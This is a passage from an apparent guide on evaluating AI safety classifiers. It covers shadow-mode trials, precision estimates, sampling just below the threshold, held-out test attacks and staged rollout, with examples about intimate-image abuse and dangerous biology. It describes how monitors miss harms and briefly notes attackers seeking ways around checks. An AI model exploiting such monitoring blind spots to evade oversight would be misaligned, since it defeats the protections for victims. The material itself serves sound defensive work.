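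The dispute is partly about whether the state may require a check, which is a separate question from whether a company should choose to run one. A company can refuse requests to undress strangers in images without deciding which swimsuits are indecent, because the request usually makes the purpose clear. For political persuasion, it can act against fake identities without restricting opinions. The objection is most convincing where the only evidence is the opinion itself. In those cases, it is better for a developer to let the model write the text and leave the user's conduct to the platform's rules and the law.

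#### Late checks leave the work to platforms and victims

The formula adds up costs regardless of who bears them. A developer that runs no check saves money, while the platform pays reviewers and the victim searches for the pictures. If the platform has not acted 48 hours after the victim reports the pictures to it, the victim can also file a report with the FTC, according to the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026).

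In the example, suppose victims need two hours to find and report each of the 90 images that the platform then removes. That is 180 hours of work for people who have already been harmed. The generation check's 5,000 false positives would take up about 83 hours in total if each affected user lost a minute.

Developers can answer that early checks also burden others, namely biologists and security engineers. That is a good reason to estimate the burden on each group separately before adding up the total. If a developer saves money only because victims do the work, regulators can require the earlier check or make the developer pay for the later one. Platforms can also make the late stage easier for victims, for example by giving each removal request a number so that the victim can track it, as the FTC (2026) suggests.

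### Trying a check before enforcing it

Most of the terms in the formula are guesses until the check runs on real traffic, but an operator can measure many of them before the check affects anyone.

#### Run it without blocking anyone

The check scores live traffic and records what it would have flagged, but every request goes ahead. Cunningham and colleagues ran their final system this way for a month. Reviewers then label a random sample of the flags. If nine of 500 are correct, precision is about 1.8%, and the true figure is probably between 0.8% and 3.4%. The operator should also break the mistakes down by user group, including by the language users write in.

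For dangerous biology, the operator should keep the existing check running throughout and run the new one alongside it. The operator should also record both checks' decisions on the same items, because it can't work out how many items both checks miss from their separate miss rates.

#### Sample what it did not flag

A random sample of unflagged traffic is almost useless for measuring rare misses. If reviewers read 10,000 unflagged exchanges and find nothing harmful, 10 million such exchanges could still include as many as 3,000 harmful ones.

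It is better to start just below the threshold. Between the medium and low thresholds in the earlier example, about one exchange in 6,400 was harmful, compared with one in a million of all unflagged exchanges. A slower classifier can read everything in that band and pass the worst cases to people. A small random sample from the rest is still useful because it may turn up a type of harm missing from the training examples.

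The operator should also keep a set of test attacks that the people who train the classifier never see. On attacks that Apollo Research had withheld, the strengthened auto mode caught about half of those it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Testing only on the earlier misses would not have revealed the new ones.

#### Enforce it narrowly

A trial without blocking can't show what people do after a refusal. Honest users may reword the request or leave, and attackers may start looking for a way around the check. Waghmare and Sufi had the same problem when they applied their rules to recorded agent sessions, because a real refusal might have changed everything the agent did next.

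The operator can start with a trial on a random tenth of users, using the high threshold, one kind of harm, and a mild response such as fallback. In the example, that would catch about seven harmful exchanges and wrongly flag about 50. Comparing these users with the rest shows whether the check drives people away and whether blocked users try again. Before starting, the operator should write down what would end the trial, such as exceeding its false-positive limit for any one group. If the trial goes well, the operator can include more users first and lower the threshold afterwards, to tell which change caused any new problem.

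The measurements also go out of date when the classifier changes, which can happen without the operator's knowledge. In Yang's study, a provider answered 50 of 112 batches with a different model version from the one he had requested. Recording the version with every decision lets the operator notice such a switch and repeat the trial.
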